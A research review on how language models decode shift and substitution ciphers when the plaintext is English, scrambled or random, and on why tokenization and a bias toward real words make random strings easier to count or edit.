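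To test whether the trained model had inferred a cipher key, Huang and colleagues added a probe, a small network trained to identify the original character from the model's internal activity. They enciphered the lower-case letters of English texts and took a majority vote of the probe's answers over a stretch of 100 characters. By the end of the 512-character context, the keys recovered this way were 99.6 per cent accurate on average over 1,000 texts. In one example, they replaced every b in a story with z. The probe's main candidates for z were at first b, h, c and m, and it later settled on b.

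Unlike the models of Korrapati and colleagues, this one received no pairs of ciphertext and plaintext letters. It relies instead on the redundancy of English, and its context is far longer than the unicity distance. Uniformly random plaintext has no redundancy, so the model would fail on it, as any decoder without pairs must.

A lexinvariant model has no reason to expect "e" in particular, but training on English still leads it to expect some symbols to be much more common than others and groups of symbols to recur as words do. Uniformly random text violates those expectations, so the model should predict it worse than a uniform guess would, at least until the context shows that the text isn't English.

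The benefit for random input is clearer when the prompt contains the answer. Huang and colleagues tested two tasks with symbols drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the lookup task, the prompt lists pairs such as A→2 and C→4, then gives one symbol, and the model has to supply its partner. In the permutation task, the model has to rearrange symbols in the way the examples show. They trained separate models on three collections of text, with either single characters or a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard model first and the lexinvariant one second.

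| Training text | Vocabulary | Lookup | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied text | Characters | 48.5 → 91.8 | 27.7 → 59.4 |
| Varied text | 32,000 tokens | 21.5 → 92.1 | 22.8 → 55.6 |
| Wikipedia | Characters | 38.3 → 59.7 | 20.8 → 60.5 |
| Wikipedia | 32,000 tokens | 8.8 → 59.4 | 9.9 → 50.9 |
| Computer code | Characters | 42.4 → 86.7 | 21.0 → 71.6 |
| Computer code | 32,000 tokens | 4.3 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 67.4 |

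The paper describes this as a fourfold improvement on average, but mean accuracy rises about threefold, from 23 to 70 per cent. With single characters, the gains range from 1.6 to 3.4 times. The largest ratios come from the bigger vocabulary, where most randomly drawn tokens are rare in ordinary text. A standard model has trained little on those tokens, whereas a lexinvariant model treats every symbol alike.

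The lookup task is close to decoding a substitution cipher from example pairs, yet the standard character models got fewer than half of the answers right. They evidently learned some lookup from ordinary text, but they do it much less reliably than they would if trained on the task itself.

Full lexinvariance is impractical for most purposes, since the model must infer what every word means from the prompt alone. Huang and colleagues also tried randomizing only a fifth of the tokens in each sequence. On a varied set of language tasks with three examples each, this was 25 per cent more likely to improve performance than to harm it. *To See the Unseen* (2026) likewise found that random vectors can help transformers with symbols that never appeared in training. It also cites earlier evidence that producing an unseen symbol, as in copying, is considerably harder for a transformer than computing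 a numerical answer from a pattern that contains one.

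## How well do large pretrained models decode messages that are not English?

Large pretrained models decode a message less accurately when the plaintext is unlikely text, even if the prompt gives them the key. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences in a common cipher but 13 per cent of scrambled ones, and GPT-4o showed a similar gap between English phrases and nonsense words. These tests used models from 2023 to early 2025 and several kinds of unlikely text, but apparently never uniformly random letters. There seem to be no comparable scores for models from 2026.

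### When the prompt gives the key

Korrapati and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on ciphers, so they knew what text the models had seen. Large general-purpose models learn from vast collections of text that their developers rarely publish. These collections include explanations of ciphers, worked examples and messages people enciphered for fun, so researchers can name a cipher in the prompt and ask the model to decode a message without first training it on the task.

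Most of these tests use shift ciphers and state the shift, so the prompt determines every letter of the answer. A perfect decoder would therefore score 100 per cent on English, scrambled sentences and random letters, and a lower score on unlikely text always reflects decoding errors.

A general-purpose model may know some shifts much better than others. People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, in online forums to hide puzzle answers and plot spoilers. A shift of 3, the Caesar cipher, is the textbook example. Success with these two may partly reflect memorized examples.

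### Likely and unlikely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that a language model would favour likely text even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a possible answer as

P(answer | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is how likely the answer is as text, before the model takes the ciphertext into account. For a decoder that implements the cipher exactly, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer but one, so the last factor has no effect. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, and slight uncertainty about the cipher is enough for the last factor to affect the output.

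Suppose a rot-13 message ends with "a bridge of their owl". A model might rate the final ciphertext word, "bjy", as 99 times as compatible with "owl" as with "own". But if "own" is 1,000 times as likely to follow "a bridge of their", the combined odds will favor "own" by about ten to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's errors should look as if it made this calculation, not that it actually does.

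The test of this prediction used three sets of sentences. The likely set contained 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second set, another language model replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The least likely set contained the second set's sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Even these sentences consist entirely of real words, unlike random letters, so they would still fit any bias a model had toward English words.

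GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the least likely ones from rot-13. An answer counted only if the whole sentence was right, which makes the difference larger than it would be word by word. For ten-word sentences with independent errors, these scores correspond to getting about 94 and 82 per cent of the words right.

The models' errors are stronger evidence for the prediction. McCoy and colleagues also changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "others" to "otters". When decoding these sentences, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both wrote the original word more often than the correct, implausible one. Random mistakes in shifting letters would hardly ever produce the original word.

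The tendency to produce familiar text was stronger with ciphers that the model handled less well. With rot-13, GPT-4's answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.4 single-letter changes. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous quotations. For one sentence about a university professor, GPT-4 produced the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. Wording elsewhere in the prompt also influenced the answers. One message with a shift of 2 began "This decision", which GPT-4 decoded as "This decryption", presumably because the instructions were about ciphers.

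### A model trained to reason

In these tests GPT-4 answered without working through the letters first. OpenAI trained o1, released as a preview in September 2024, specifically to solve problems by writing out a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 the same kinds of sentences in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On shift ciphers, o1 was 92 per cent accurate for the most likely sentences and 47 per cent accurate for the least likely.

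Both of o1's scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is slightly wider, at 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4. Assuming again that errors are independent, reasoning made the biggest difference on the most likely sentences, where o1 made about an eighth as many word errors as GPT-4. On the least likely sentences, it made more than a third as many.

The o1 model also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely sentences than on likely ones, so the unlikely ones seem to have been harder for it even when it decoded them correctly. Rot-13 is over 100 times as common in web text as rot-12, but o1 did about equally well with both on the likeliest sentences. On less likely sentences, it did worse with rot-12.

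McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the preference for likely text could persist after this training. It could affect each word as the model writes it, as in earlier models. It could also affect which line of reasoning the model chooses, if one that ends in a sensible sentence looks more convincing than one that ends in gibberish.

### Correct letters, wrong answers

Scrambled sentences still contain ordinary words, but Prabhakar and colleagues used single words, some of them nonsense. They made each one by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter token, so every answer had seven letters and two tokens. They then sorted the words by the probability a smaller language model assigned them. The most probable group contained words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained strings such as "xcbrouw".

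Their prompt asked GPT-4 to write the decoded letters one at a time and then the complete word, which shows whether an error arose in the decoding or afterwards. The table adds up their counts for two shifts, with 100 words in each row.

| Shift | Plaintext | All letters decoded correctly | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common words | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Common words | 16 | 70 |
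| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4 decoded individual letters about equally well for common words and nonsense strings. Nearly all of the difference in its final answers came from combining the letters. With a shift of 4, it turned 34 wrong lists of letters into the right common word, but only one into the right nonsense string. It also turned 14 correct lists for nonsense strings into wrong answers, compared with seven for common words.

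So most of GPT-4's apparent skill at decoding English here is the ability to guess a word from a partly wrong spelling. That ability is useful when the message is English, and a person solving a puzzle would use it too, but the score on common words overstates how well GPT-4 applies the cipher. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, across all shifts, the final answers were generally less accurate than the decoded letters, and that the drop was larger for nonsense. The big gains for common words at these two shifts may therefore be unusual.

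A preference for English can't explain all the repairs with rot-13. GPT-4 turned 19 wrong lists into correct nonsense strings with a shift of 13, but only one with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it has learned rot-13 well enough to go straight from the ciphertext to the answer, even when its written steps are wrong. This is a kind of memorization of the familiar cipher's letter pairs, since the model is very unlikely to have memorized the enciphered form of a string like "xcbrouw".

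Prabhakar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a version of the task that used numbers instead of letters. The prompt gave a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11, and GPT-4 had to subtract the shift from each number, wrapping round at 26. Its accuracy was almost perfect at every shift. With letters, its accuracy averaged 32 per cent when it wrote out its steps and was zero at most shifts when it didn't.

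The comparison isn't quite fair, because the number prompt spelled out the arithmetic and the ordinary letter prompt did not. A third prompt helps to separate the effect of spelling out the arithmetic from the effect of using numbers. It used letters but gave the same formula and explained how to convert each letter to a number, starting with 0 for "a". GPT-4 did better with this prompt than with the ordinary one, but it still did best at a shift of 13. It could evidently do the subtraction, so the remaining errors must involve converting between letters and numbers or writing the final word. A sequence of numbers also has no familiar spelling that the model could write by mistake.

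### English phrases and nonsense words

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) compares English with nonsense most directly. Musawi and Lu wanted a test that models couldn't pass just because they had seen the answers in training, and chose the shift cipher because anyone can make up new messages. They wrote 25 short English texts, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 nonsense ones, such as "olksad twuqwej". They enciphered each text with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and asked models both to decode and to encode.

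The paper doesn't explain how the nonsense was produced. Two of the published examples, "olksad twuqwej" and "rakibo zlmqwe", contain "qwe", the first three letters on an English keyboard, which suggests that someone typed them by hand. The examples are closer to uniformly random letters than scrambled sentences are, but they probably aren't uniformly random.

The smaller open models that Musawi and Lu tested, from the Llama and Qwen families, failed almost completely on both kinds of text. The results for GPT-4o, from December 2024, are more informative. The table shows how often the model decoded the whole text correctly when the prompt stated the shift and left the answer format open. Each figure is based on 25 texts.

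| Task | Plaintext | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The numbers of correct answers on decoded nonsense at the three shifts were 7, 10 and 8, but these differences mean little with so few texts. A score of 7 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14 to 48 per cent. The gap between English and nonsense is much too large to be chance at a shift of 3 (25 correct against 7) and is probably real at a shift of 9 (17 against 8).

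GPT-4o could score low on nonsense even while decoding most letters correctly. For a text of 13 letters, getting 91 per cent of the letters right would produce a perfect answer only about 28 per cent of the time. The scores for single letters are consistent with this. With a shift of 3, and with encoding and decoding combined, the first letter of the output was right for 94 per cent of nonsense texts, the second for 82 per cent and the third for 76 per cent.

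GPT-4o could set out the rule correctly but often failed to apply it to a particular text. When Musawi and Lu asked it to write out a table of letter pairs before answering, every properly formatted table was correct, for both English and nonsense. Yet with a shift of 6, it then got only 10 per cent of the English texts right and none of the nonsense. When they asked for a computer program, the program always worked, even when the answer GPT-4o gave alongside it was wrong.

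Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour in a given test. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend the same distinction for language models, since a failure may reflect the wording of a question or the method of evaluation. By that standard, GPT-4o was competent at shift ciphers even though it performed poorly when the message was nonsense.

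### Memorized words, fluent answers or chunked tokens?

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap mainly to memorization. The simplest explanation, they argue, is that GPT-4o had learned the enciphered forms of common English words, especially for a shift of 3, so it would recognize "jrrg" as "good" without decoding it.

The encoding results support this explanation. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o encoded 16 of the 25 English texts correctly, but only one of the nonsense texts. The correct output is gibberish in both cases, so a preference for fluent output can't explain the difference, but familiarity with enciphered words, such as "jrrg" for "good", would. The advantage also disappeared at a shift of 6, where the enciphered words are much rarer on the web. McCoy and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference in rot-13, where GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 per cent of likely sentences and 11 per cent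 of the least likely.

Memorized words explain less of the decoding results. At a shift of 9, GPT-4o couldn't encode a single English text, which suggests that it had memorized few enciphered words at that shift. It still decoded English more than twice as often as nonsense. A preference for fluent English explains this difference, because it applies at every shift. It also explains an answer that Musawi and Lu quote, in which GPT-4o correctly listed all twelve letters of "rakibo zlmqwe" but then wrote "ranker zlmqwe". Memorized ciphertext can't have caused that error, because GPT-4o had already decoded every letter.

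The size of the errors also fits, but less clearly. Musawi and Lu measured the character error rate, the number of single-letter changes needed to correct an answer divided by the length of the correct text. GPT-4o's error rate was sometimes lower on nonsense than on English when the prompt asked for the answer alone or for a table first.

| Prompt | Shift | English | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
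| Answer only | 6 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Answer only | 9 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Answer only | 12 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Table first | 6 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Table first | 9 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Table first | 12 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

One plausible reason is that when a model fails on English, it tends to produce some other English phrase, with most of the letters wrong, as with GPT-4's quotations. When it fails on nonsense, it has no familiar phrase to substitute, so it gets more of the letters right. However, these figures combine encoding with decoding, and the pattern doesn't hold for the open-ended prompt, where GPT-4o usually wrote out its decoding steps. With that prompt, the error rate was lower on English at every shift.

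The grouping of letters into tokens could also make nonsense harder to decode, because a common word is often a single token while a made-up one splits into several rarer pieces. This can't be the main cause of the gaps in the other two experiments. Prabhakar and colleagues used only answers that were exactly two tokens long, and GPT-4's accuracy with rot-13 still fell from 70 to 26 per cent. McCoy and colleagues replaced words with others of the same length in tokens, and then only shuffled the words. They also found that GPT-4 could spell 1,000 single-token words with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

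Musawi and Lu didn't match token counts, so the grouping of letters into tokens may have contributed to their larger gap. It could also explain some mistakes that don't make the output more like English. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "udnler coptzh". R1 got it wrong every time, and in four of the five answers it swapped neighbouring letters, as in "copthz", which made the output no closer to English.

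The evidence suggests that these models decoded nonsense worse mainly because of a bias toward fluent English, and that memorized ciphertext widened the gap at popular shifts. The reasoning models also showed this bias. R1 decoded "rakibo zlmqwe" correctly, but only after repeatedly questioning an answer that made no sense in English. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, often kept questioning its answer until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and it decoded none of the nonsense texts. A larger limit might have raised that score. Still, QwQ-32B's behavior is an example of the second route that McCoy and colleagues proposed, in which a model rejects sound reasoning because the result looks implausible.

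### Learning a cipher from examples

All of these prompts named the shift, whereas the small transformers of Korrapati and colleagues had to find the key from examples. Large models are surprisingly bad at this for ciphers of the same kind. When Musawi and Lu added 50 solved texts to the prompt for shifts of 6, 9 and 12, GPT-4o's accuracy on English hardly improved. The examples covered the whole alphabet, so a program that looked up each letter would have made no mistakes.

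GPT-4 also seems to have relied more on what it had already learned about the cipher than on the example in the prompt. In one test, Prabhakar and colleagues described rot-13 but gave a worked example that used a shift of 14. Accuracy with rot-13 stayed about the same. Replacing the decoded letters in the example with random ones also made little difference.

These results don't show that large models can't look things up, because the examples were laid out differently. The small transformers read each pair of matching letters as neighbouring tokens. Musawi and Lu's examples gave the whole plaintext and then the whole ciphertext, so the model had to match up letters inside multi-letter tokens before it could use them.

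In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by enciphering whole tokens. They took ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a product review is positive, and replaced some of the tokens in the text with others of similar frequency. In one version, the replacement was consistent, so "school", for example, always became "apple". In the other, they picked a new random replacement each time a token appeared. The prompt contained solved examples in the same version as the question.

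The two versions look equally strange and alter the same tokens, but only the consistent one has a rule to learn. Both disrupt the model's recall of ordinary text to a similar degree, so any difference in accuracy should come from what the model learned in the prompt. A bias toward fluent output can't produce a difference, because the answers are the same simple choices in both versions. This comparison is cleaner than one between English and nonsense, which also changes the likelihood of the answer.

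Accuracy was mostly higher with consistent replacement, as expected, but the differences were small. Fang and colleagues compared four models on four tasks, with 20 solved examples. Consistent replacement gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy was equal in one and slightly lower in two, and the average gain over all 16 was about 3.3 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on product reviews, the gain grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50. The 70-billion-weight version was more accurate overall but gained no more from consistency than the 8B version did.

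A model could benefit from consistent replacement without deciphering anything. If "love" always becomes "today", it could learn from the examples that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive, and never connect the word with "love". Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of deciphering in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. As a consistently replaced token recurred, the model increasingly ranked the substitute above the original as a prediction for that position. This trend did not appear when tokens were replaced at random. That shows the model had learned where the substitute belongs in a sentence, a step towards deciphering. Fang and colleagues describe this evidence as promising but weak.

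In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) used ciphers to study how models learn a new language from a prompt. They permuted the letters of ten widely used languages, keeping vowels as vowels and consonants as consonants, and presented each result as a newly discovered language. French, for example, became "Gerestal". They did this rather than use a rare language because few people can judge the results in one, and the model may have seen some of it. The main model, GPT-5.1, received the text along with word lists, sample translations and notes on grammar.

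These materials helped GPT-5.1 translate into English, but the translations remained poor. Even with all the materials, only 11.9 per cent scored better than the worst possible mark on a measure that counts errors by severity. When the model translated from English into the invented languages, only 1 per cent did. The same model translates the undisguised languages well, so much of its usual performance depends on having learned the language in training.

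Bafna and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.1 could break the cipher. For 150 texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, they asked it to guess the language, work out the cipher, recover the original and translate it. It failed throughout. It usually guessed English, except on the Polish texts, and the text it recovered had almost nothing in common with the original.

GPT-5.1 probably had enough information to break at least some of these ciphers. About 28 letters of ciphertext are usually enough to determine the key of a substitution cipher over English, and these texts were whole paragraphs. The prompts also listed enciphered names with their meanings, which should have revealed part of the key for languages in the Latin alphabet. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that more specific instructions or a different setup might work. Breaking a cipher with an unknown key is much harder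 than applying a stated shift, so this failure is not evidence that GPT-5.1 would do badly when given the shift.

### The missing measurement for current models

Both cipher studies that test for in-context learning use natural text as their plaintext. Their enciphered messages keep the word order and word repetition of real sentences, which makes them useful for studying language. But they can't show how well a model would decode a message whose plaintext had no structure.

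No one appears to have measured how accurately the strongest models of 2026 decode enciphered random letters. The scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 are a poor guide, because o1 alone raised accuracy on the least likely sentences from 13 to 47 per cent within about a year of the first study. GPT-5.5 and other recent models can also copy long strings of random letters almost without error, so a bias towards English doesn't stop them from writing text that isn't English. Decoding adds a step for each letter, but the step is simple when the model is given the shift.

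For large pretrained models, the length of the message may matter more than whether it is English. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, without tools, on tasks that have exactly one correct output sequence. The chance of a correct answer stayed high for short sequences but dropped sharply beyond a certain length. A cipher test with short messages could therefore give perfect scores on both English and random letters and miss a difference that appears only in longer messages. With tools, a model can run a decoding program that gives the right answer whatever the plaintext is, and GPT-4o could already write a correct one in 2024.

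## Why are random strings sometimes easier than English words?

Large language models often do better on random strings than on English words at tasks such as counting or deleting letters. Good evidence supports two causes. Tokenizers split English into larger chunks than random text, which makes the letters in English words harder for a model to use. Models also tend to write real words even when the right answer isn't one. The same bias made nonsense messages harder to decode, but here it hurts performance on English, because the correct output is often a word with its letters changed.

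### How a tokenizer splits text

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The procedure starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many times. A program then tokenizes new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so a given word always splits in the same way.

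Suppose the sample is "the then there". The pairs t-h and h-e each occur three times. If the procedure merges t and h first, it next merges "th" and e. The word "there" then becomes the|r|e, while "xqtz" remains four separate letters because no merge applies to it.

Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In examples from *SyntaxBench*, "getter" and "terminal" are one token each, while "undeclared" splits into unde|cl|ared. One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits "linguistics" into ling|u|istics, as Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*.

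Random strings rarely contain sequences common enough to have become long tokens. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, notes that a string like "fxqg" won't have a token of its own. Its random strings of consonants averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for its English words. Most models did at least as well on the random strings as on the words in every task but one.

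### English words against strings of the same length

*SyntaxBench* tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The five main tasks were counting the characters in a string, checking whether it contains a given letter, recognizing palindromes, counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another, and picking the longest string from a list. The random strings for these tasks had the same lengths as English dictionary words, with letters drawn uniformly from a to z. Every model failed a sixth task, which was to extract the text between two character positions in a long document.

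There were 197 comparisons between English and random input, covering different models, tasks, numbers of worked examples and reasoning settings. After a correction for the number of tests, 25 comparisons showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of them.

The other 172 comparisons don't show that English and random strings were equally hard. Many scores were close to 100 per cent, and each counting test had only 200 strings of each kind. In counting tests with four worked examples, a lead of 7.5 percentage points for random strings was significant, but a lead of 5.5 was not. The five models tested with reasoning switched on scored higher on random strings in 20 of the 25 four-example comparisons on the main tasks, and higher on English in four.

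One of the two significant results in favour of English came from DeepSeek-R1-32B, in a configuration that gave valid answers to only 62 per cent of questions, so formatting failures may explain it. The other came from Gemma 4 31B on the task of counting single-letter changes.

Model size also mattered. The table shows how often three models from the Qwen3.5 family counted the characters correctly after four examples.

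| Model size | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| 9 billion | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| 27 billion | 91.5% | 100% |

The smallest model's advantage on English is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Still, the pattern suggests that short tokens help only if a model can count them reliably.

### Length, tokens and letters per token

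*SyntaxBench* attributes the advantage of random strings to tokenization, proposing that larger tokens hide more of the letters. English averaged 3.169 characters per token and random strings 1.892, so a ten-letter English word typically takes about three tokens and a ten-letter random string about five.

The paper supports this by grouping the strings by token count. Without examples or reasoning, accuracy at counting the characters in English words fell from 97.7 per cent for one-token words to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100 to 75 per cent. Accuracy was higher for random strings than for English words at every token count that included both.

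However, these figures don't separate the effect of tokenization from that of length. English words with more tokens are usually longer. At the average rates, a four-token English word has about 13 letters, while a four-token random string has about eight. A model that made more mistakes on longer strings, regardless of tokenization, would produce both the decline and the lead for random strings at equal token counts.

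Length can't explain the overall advantage, because the two sets of strings had the same lengths. Token count can't explain it either, because random strings have more tokens. If extra tokens were what made counting hard, random strings would be harder.

The number of letters per token is still a plausible cause, but it can't alone explain why models counted the letters correctly in 43 of 44 one-token words. Perhaps models learn the lengths of common tokens as facts and make mistakes when they have to add several lengths. For "undeclared", the sum is 4 + 2 + 4, and Gemma 4 31B answered 11 instead of 10. The tokens in a random string mostly have one or two letters, so adding their lengths is close to ordinary counting.

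*SyntaxBench* also reports that nearly all the off-by-one errors on English words involved multi-letter tokens. This is weak evidence, because most of the words that models counted correctly must have contained such tokens too.

A larger study, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), suggests that both length and tokenization matter. It tested seven models on strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text. Accuracy at counting a particular letter had an average correlation of −0.21 with string length and −0.05 with the number of tokens. Longer strings usually have more tokens, so the second correlation may hide an effect of splitting. If length and token count have a correlation above about 0.23, which seems likely, then among strings of the same length, a linear fit would predict slightly higher accuracy for those with more tokens.

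The effect was clearer when models had to give a letter's position. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven models, and its errors were more closely related to the length of the token containing the letter than to any other property Uzan and Pinter measured. Long tokens apparently make it harder to locate a letter within a word.

Some tasks may also be easier with random strings for reasons unrelated to tokens. For example, two random letters match less often than two letters from English words, so changing one random string into another usually means replacing nearly every letter. A model could get close to the right number of changes by giving the length of the longer string.

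### Splitting the same word differently

A more direct test keeps the word and changes only its tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave models text split into single characters. The vocabulary allows this split, but the standard tokenizer never produces it for ordinary words. Each word's spelling and length stay the same, so neither can explain a change in accuracy.

Llama 3.1 8B was asked to count the most common letter in words that are normally one token. Its accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent when each letter was a separate token. Combining letters into one token therefore causes some errors, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong when the letters were separate.

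In another task, the model had to write five words whose initials spelled a given string of five uniformly random letters. Splitting the input into single letters raised accuracy from 49.7 to 57.4 per cent. The tokenization problem therefore affects random strings too, since their tokens often contain two or more letters.

These gains probably understate the benefit of seeing individual letters, because the unusual splits themselves lower performance. Across 20 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to spelling, three models kept 62 to 91 per cent of their normal performance when the text was split into single characters. More capable models lost less. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that the loss also depends on the language, and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) finds that varying the splits during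 training reduces it.

Models became able to cope with unusual splits when developers trained them to follow instructions. Earlier versions of the same models, trained only to continue text, wrote garbled replies such as "haviin gauests", though they could still repeat over 90 per cent of the oddly split words correctly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models treated the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitated them. A model can therefore do poorly on unusual tokens even when it recognizes the words.

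### The pull of familiar words

In *EXECUTE*, a multilingual successor to their earlier benchmark, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) separated the effect of small tokens from the effect of familiar English words. They gave Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) the same English tasks in three forms: ordinary text, text that the tokenizer was forced to split into single bytes, and text with each Latin letter replaced by a fixed Amharic one. This substitution cipher keeps each word's structure but makes the word unrecognizable to the model. The tokenizer usually splits each Amharic character into several bytes. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

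| Task | Ordinary English | Single bytes | Amharic letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Delete a letter | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Replace a letter | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 |
| Swap two letters | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |
| Join separated letters into a word | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100 |

The model averaged 36 per cent accuracy on the four editing tasks with ordinary English, 48 per cent with single bytes and 98 per cent with Amharic letters. Smaller tokens helped a little, and making the words unrecognizable helped much more. The model did almost as well on real Amharic, and on two other languages it had probably hardly ever seen.

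Edman and colleagues attribute this to the model's preference for real words. Adding b after every e in "there" gives "thebreb", which a model trained on English treats as a mistake. The enciphered version has no familiar spelling that the model might produce instead of the right answer.

The difference between 48 and 98 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of familiar words. Forcing English into single bytes disrupted the model in other ways. It scored zero on joining letters, and when asked to insert a whole word into a sentence, it got only 1.4 per cent right, compared with 96.6 per cent for ordinary English. The Amharic version didn't have the same handicap, because small tokens are the normal input for Amharic letters.

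The bias towards real words can make random strings easier for a model to change but harder to reproduce. In the 2024 benchmark, joining separated letters was the only task that was generally harder with random strings. Some models added vowels to make a real word, turning "c q n r w" into "conquer". Llama 3 70B made this kind of mistake especially often.

This bias can't explain every advantage of random strings. The answer to a counting question is a number, so there is no real word for the model to output by mistake. Tokenization is the more likely cause for counting questions, and Zheng and colleagues' result supports this explanation.

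### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes receives each letter of an English word separately from the start of training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained such models and standard ones on about the same amount of text, then fine-tuned both on a mixture that included spelling and editing tasks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their largest models, which have 3 billion weights.

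| Task | Standard model, words | Standard model, random | Byte model, words | Byte model, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Join separated letters | 82.0 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replace a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Swap two letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100 | 100 |

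The standard model did much better on random strings than on English words, while the byte model did about equally well on both. Both had learned English, so knowing the language doesn't by itself make words harder to edit. The standard model was also better at joining random strings than words, unlike the models in the 2024 benchmark. Fine-tuning may have weakened its bias toward real words, in which case tokenization would explain most of the remaining gap.

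String length could also have contributed to the gap. Wang and colleagues' example of a random string, "bdj", has only three letters, and they don't report matching random strings and words by length. The byte model also did more computation, because it processed about four times as many tokens for the same text. These differences make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from seeing the letters.

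Other byte models have done much less well, so access to the letters isn't enough. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a model that reads bytes but groups them into larger units inserted letters correctly 7.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent for a standard model. The byte model was better at spelling, scoring 97.3 per cent compared with 91.5 per cent.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained small models to find out why this grouping causes trouble. A 12-layer model in which ten layers worked on whole words rather than individual bytes got none of the editing tasks right, even after training on those tasks alone. When they applied attention in those ten layers to individual bytes, the score rose to 64 per cent. A model that used bytes throughout reached 94 per cent, and a standard model reached 35.5 per cent.

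Practice on the tasks mattered too. In larger versions with 24 layers, the score of the pure byte model fell from 97.5 to 55.8 per cent when the tasks made up only 1 per cent of the final training data, and the standard model's fell from 46.4 to 33.1 per cent. *Bolmo* (2025) reports a similar effect in a larger model converted from ordinary tokens to bytes. The original model, Olmo 3, scored 56.9 per cent on the 2024 benchmark. Further training that included such tasks raised this to 72.9 per cent without changing the tokenizer. The converted version scored 78.6 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the training.

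### Random tokens and random characters

Drawing tokens at random from a model's vocabulary is a different test from drawing letters at random. Random tokens include whole words, fragments of computer code and pieces of other languages, and the researcher gives them to the model directly, without using the tokenizer. Random letters first go through the tokenizer, which splits them mostly into tokens of one or two letters.

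There are 26 single letters and 676 two-letter combinations. Even if each had its own token, they would make up only 1.4 per cent of a 49,152-token vocabulary. A uniformly random token from that vocabulary carries 15.6 bits of information. With the average number of letters per token in *SyntaxBench*, a token of random letters carries about 8.9 bits. In a random-letter string of 1,000 tokens, most tokens would occur more than once. A model copying the string therefore often has to match several tokens to find its place, whereas one is usually enough in a string of random tokens.

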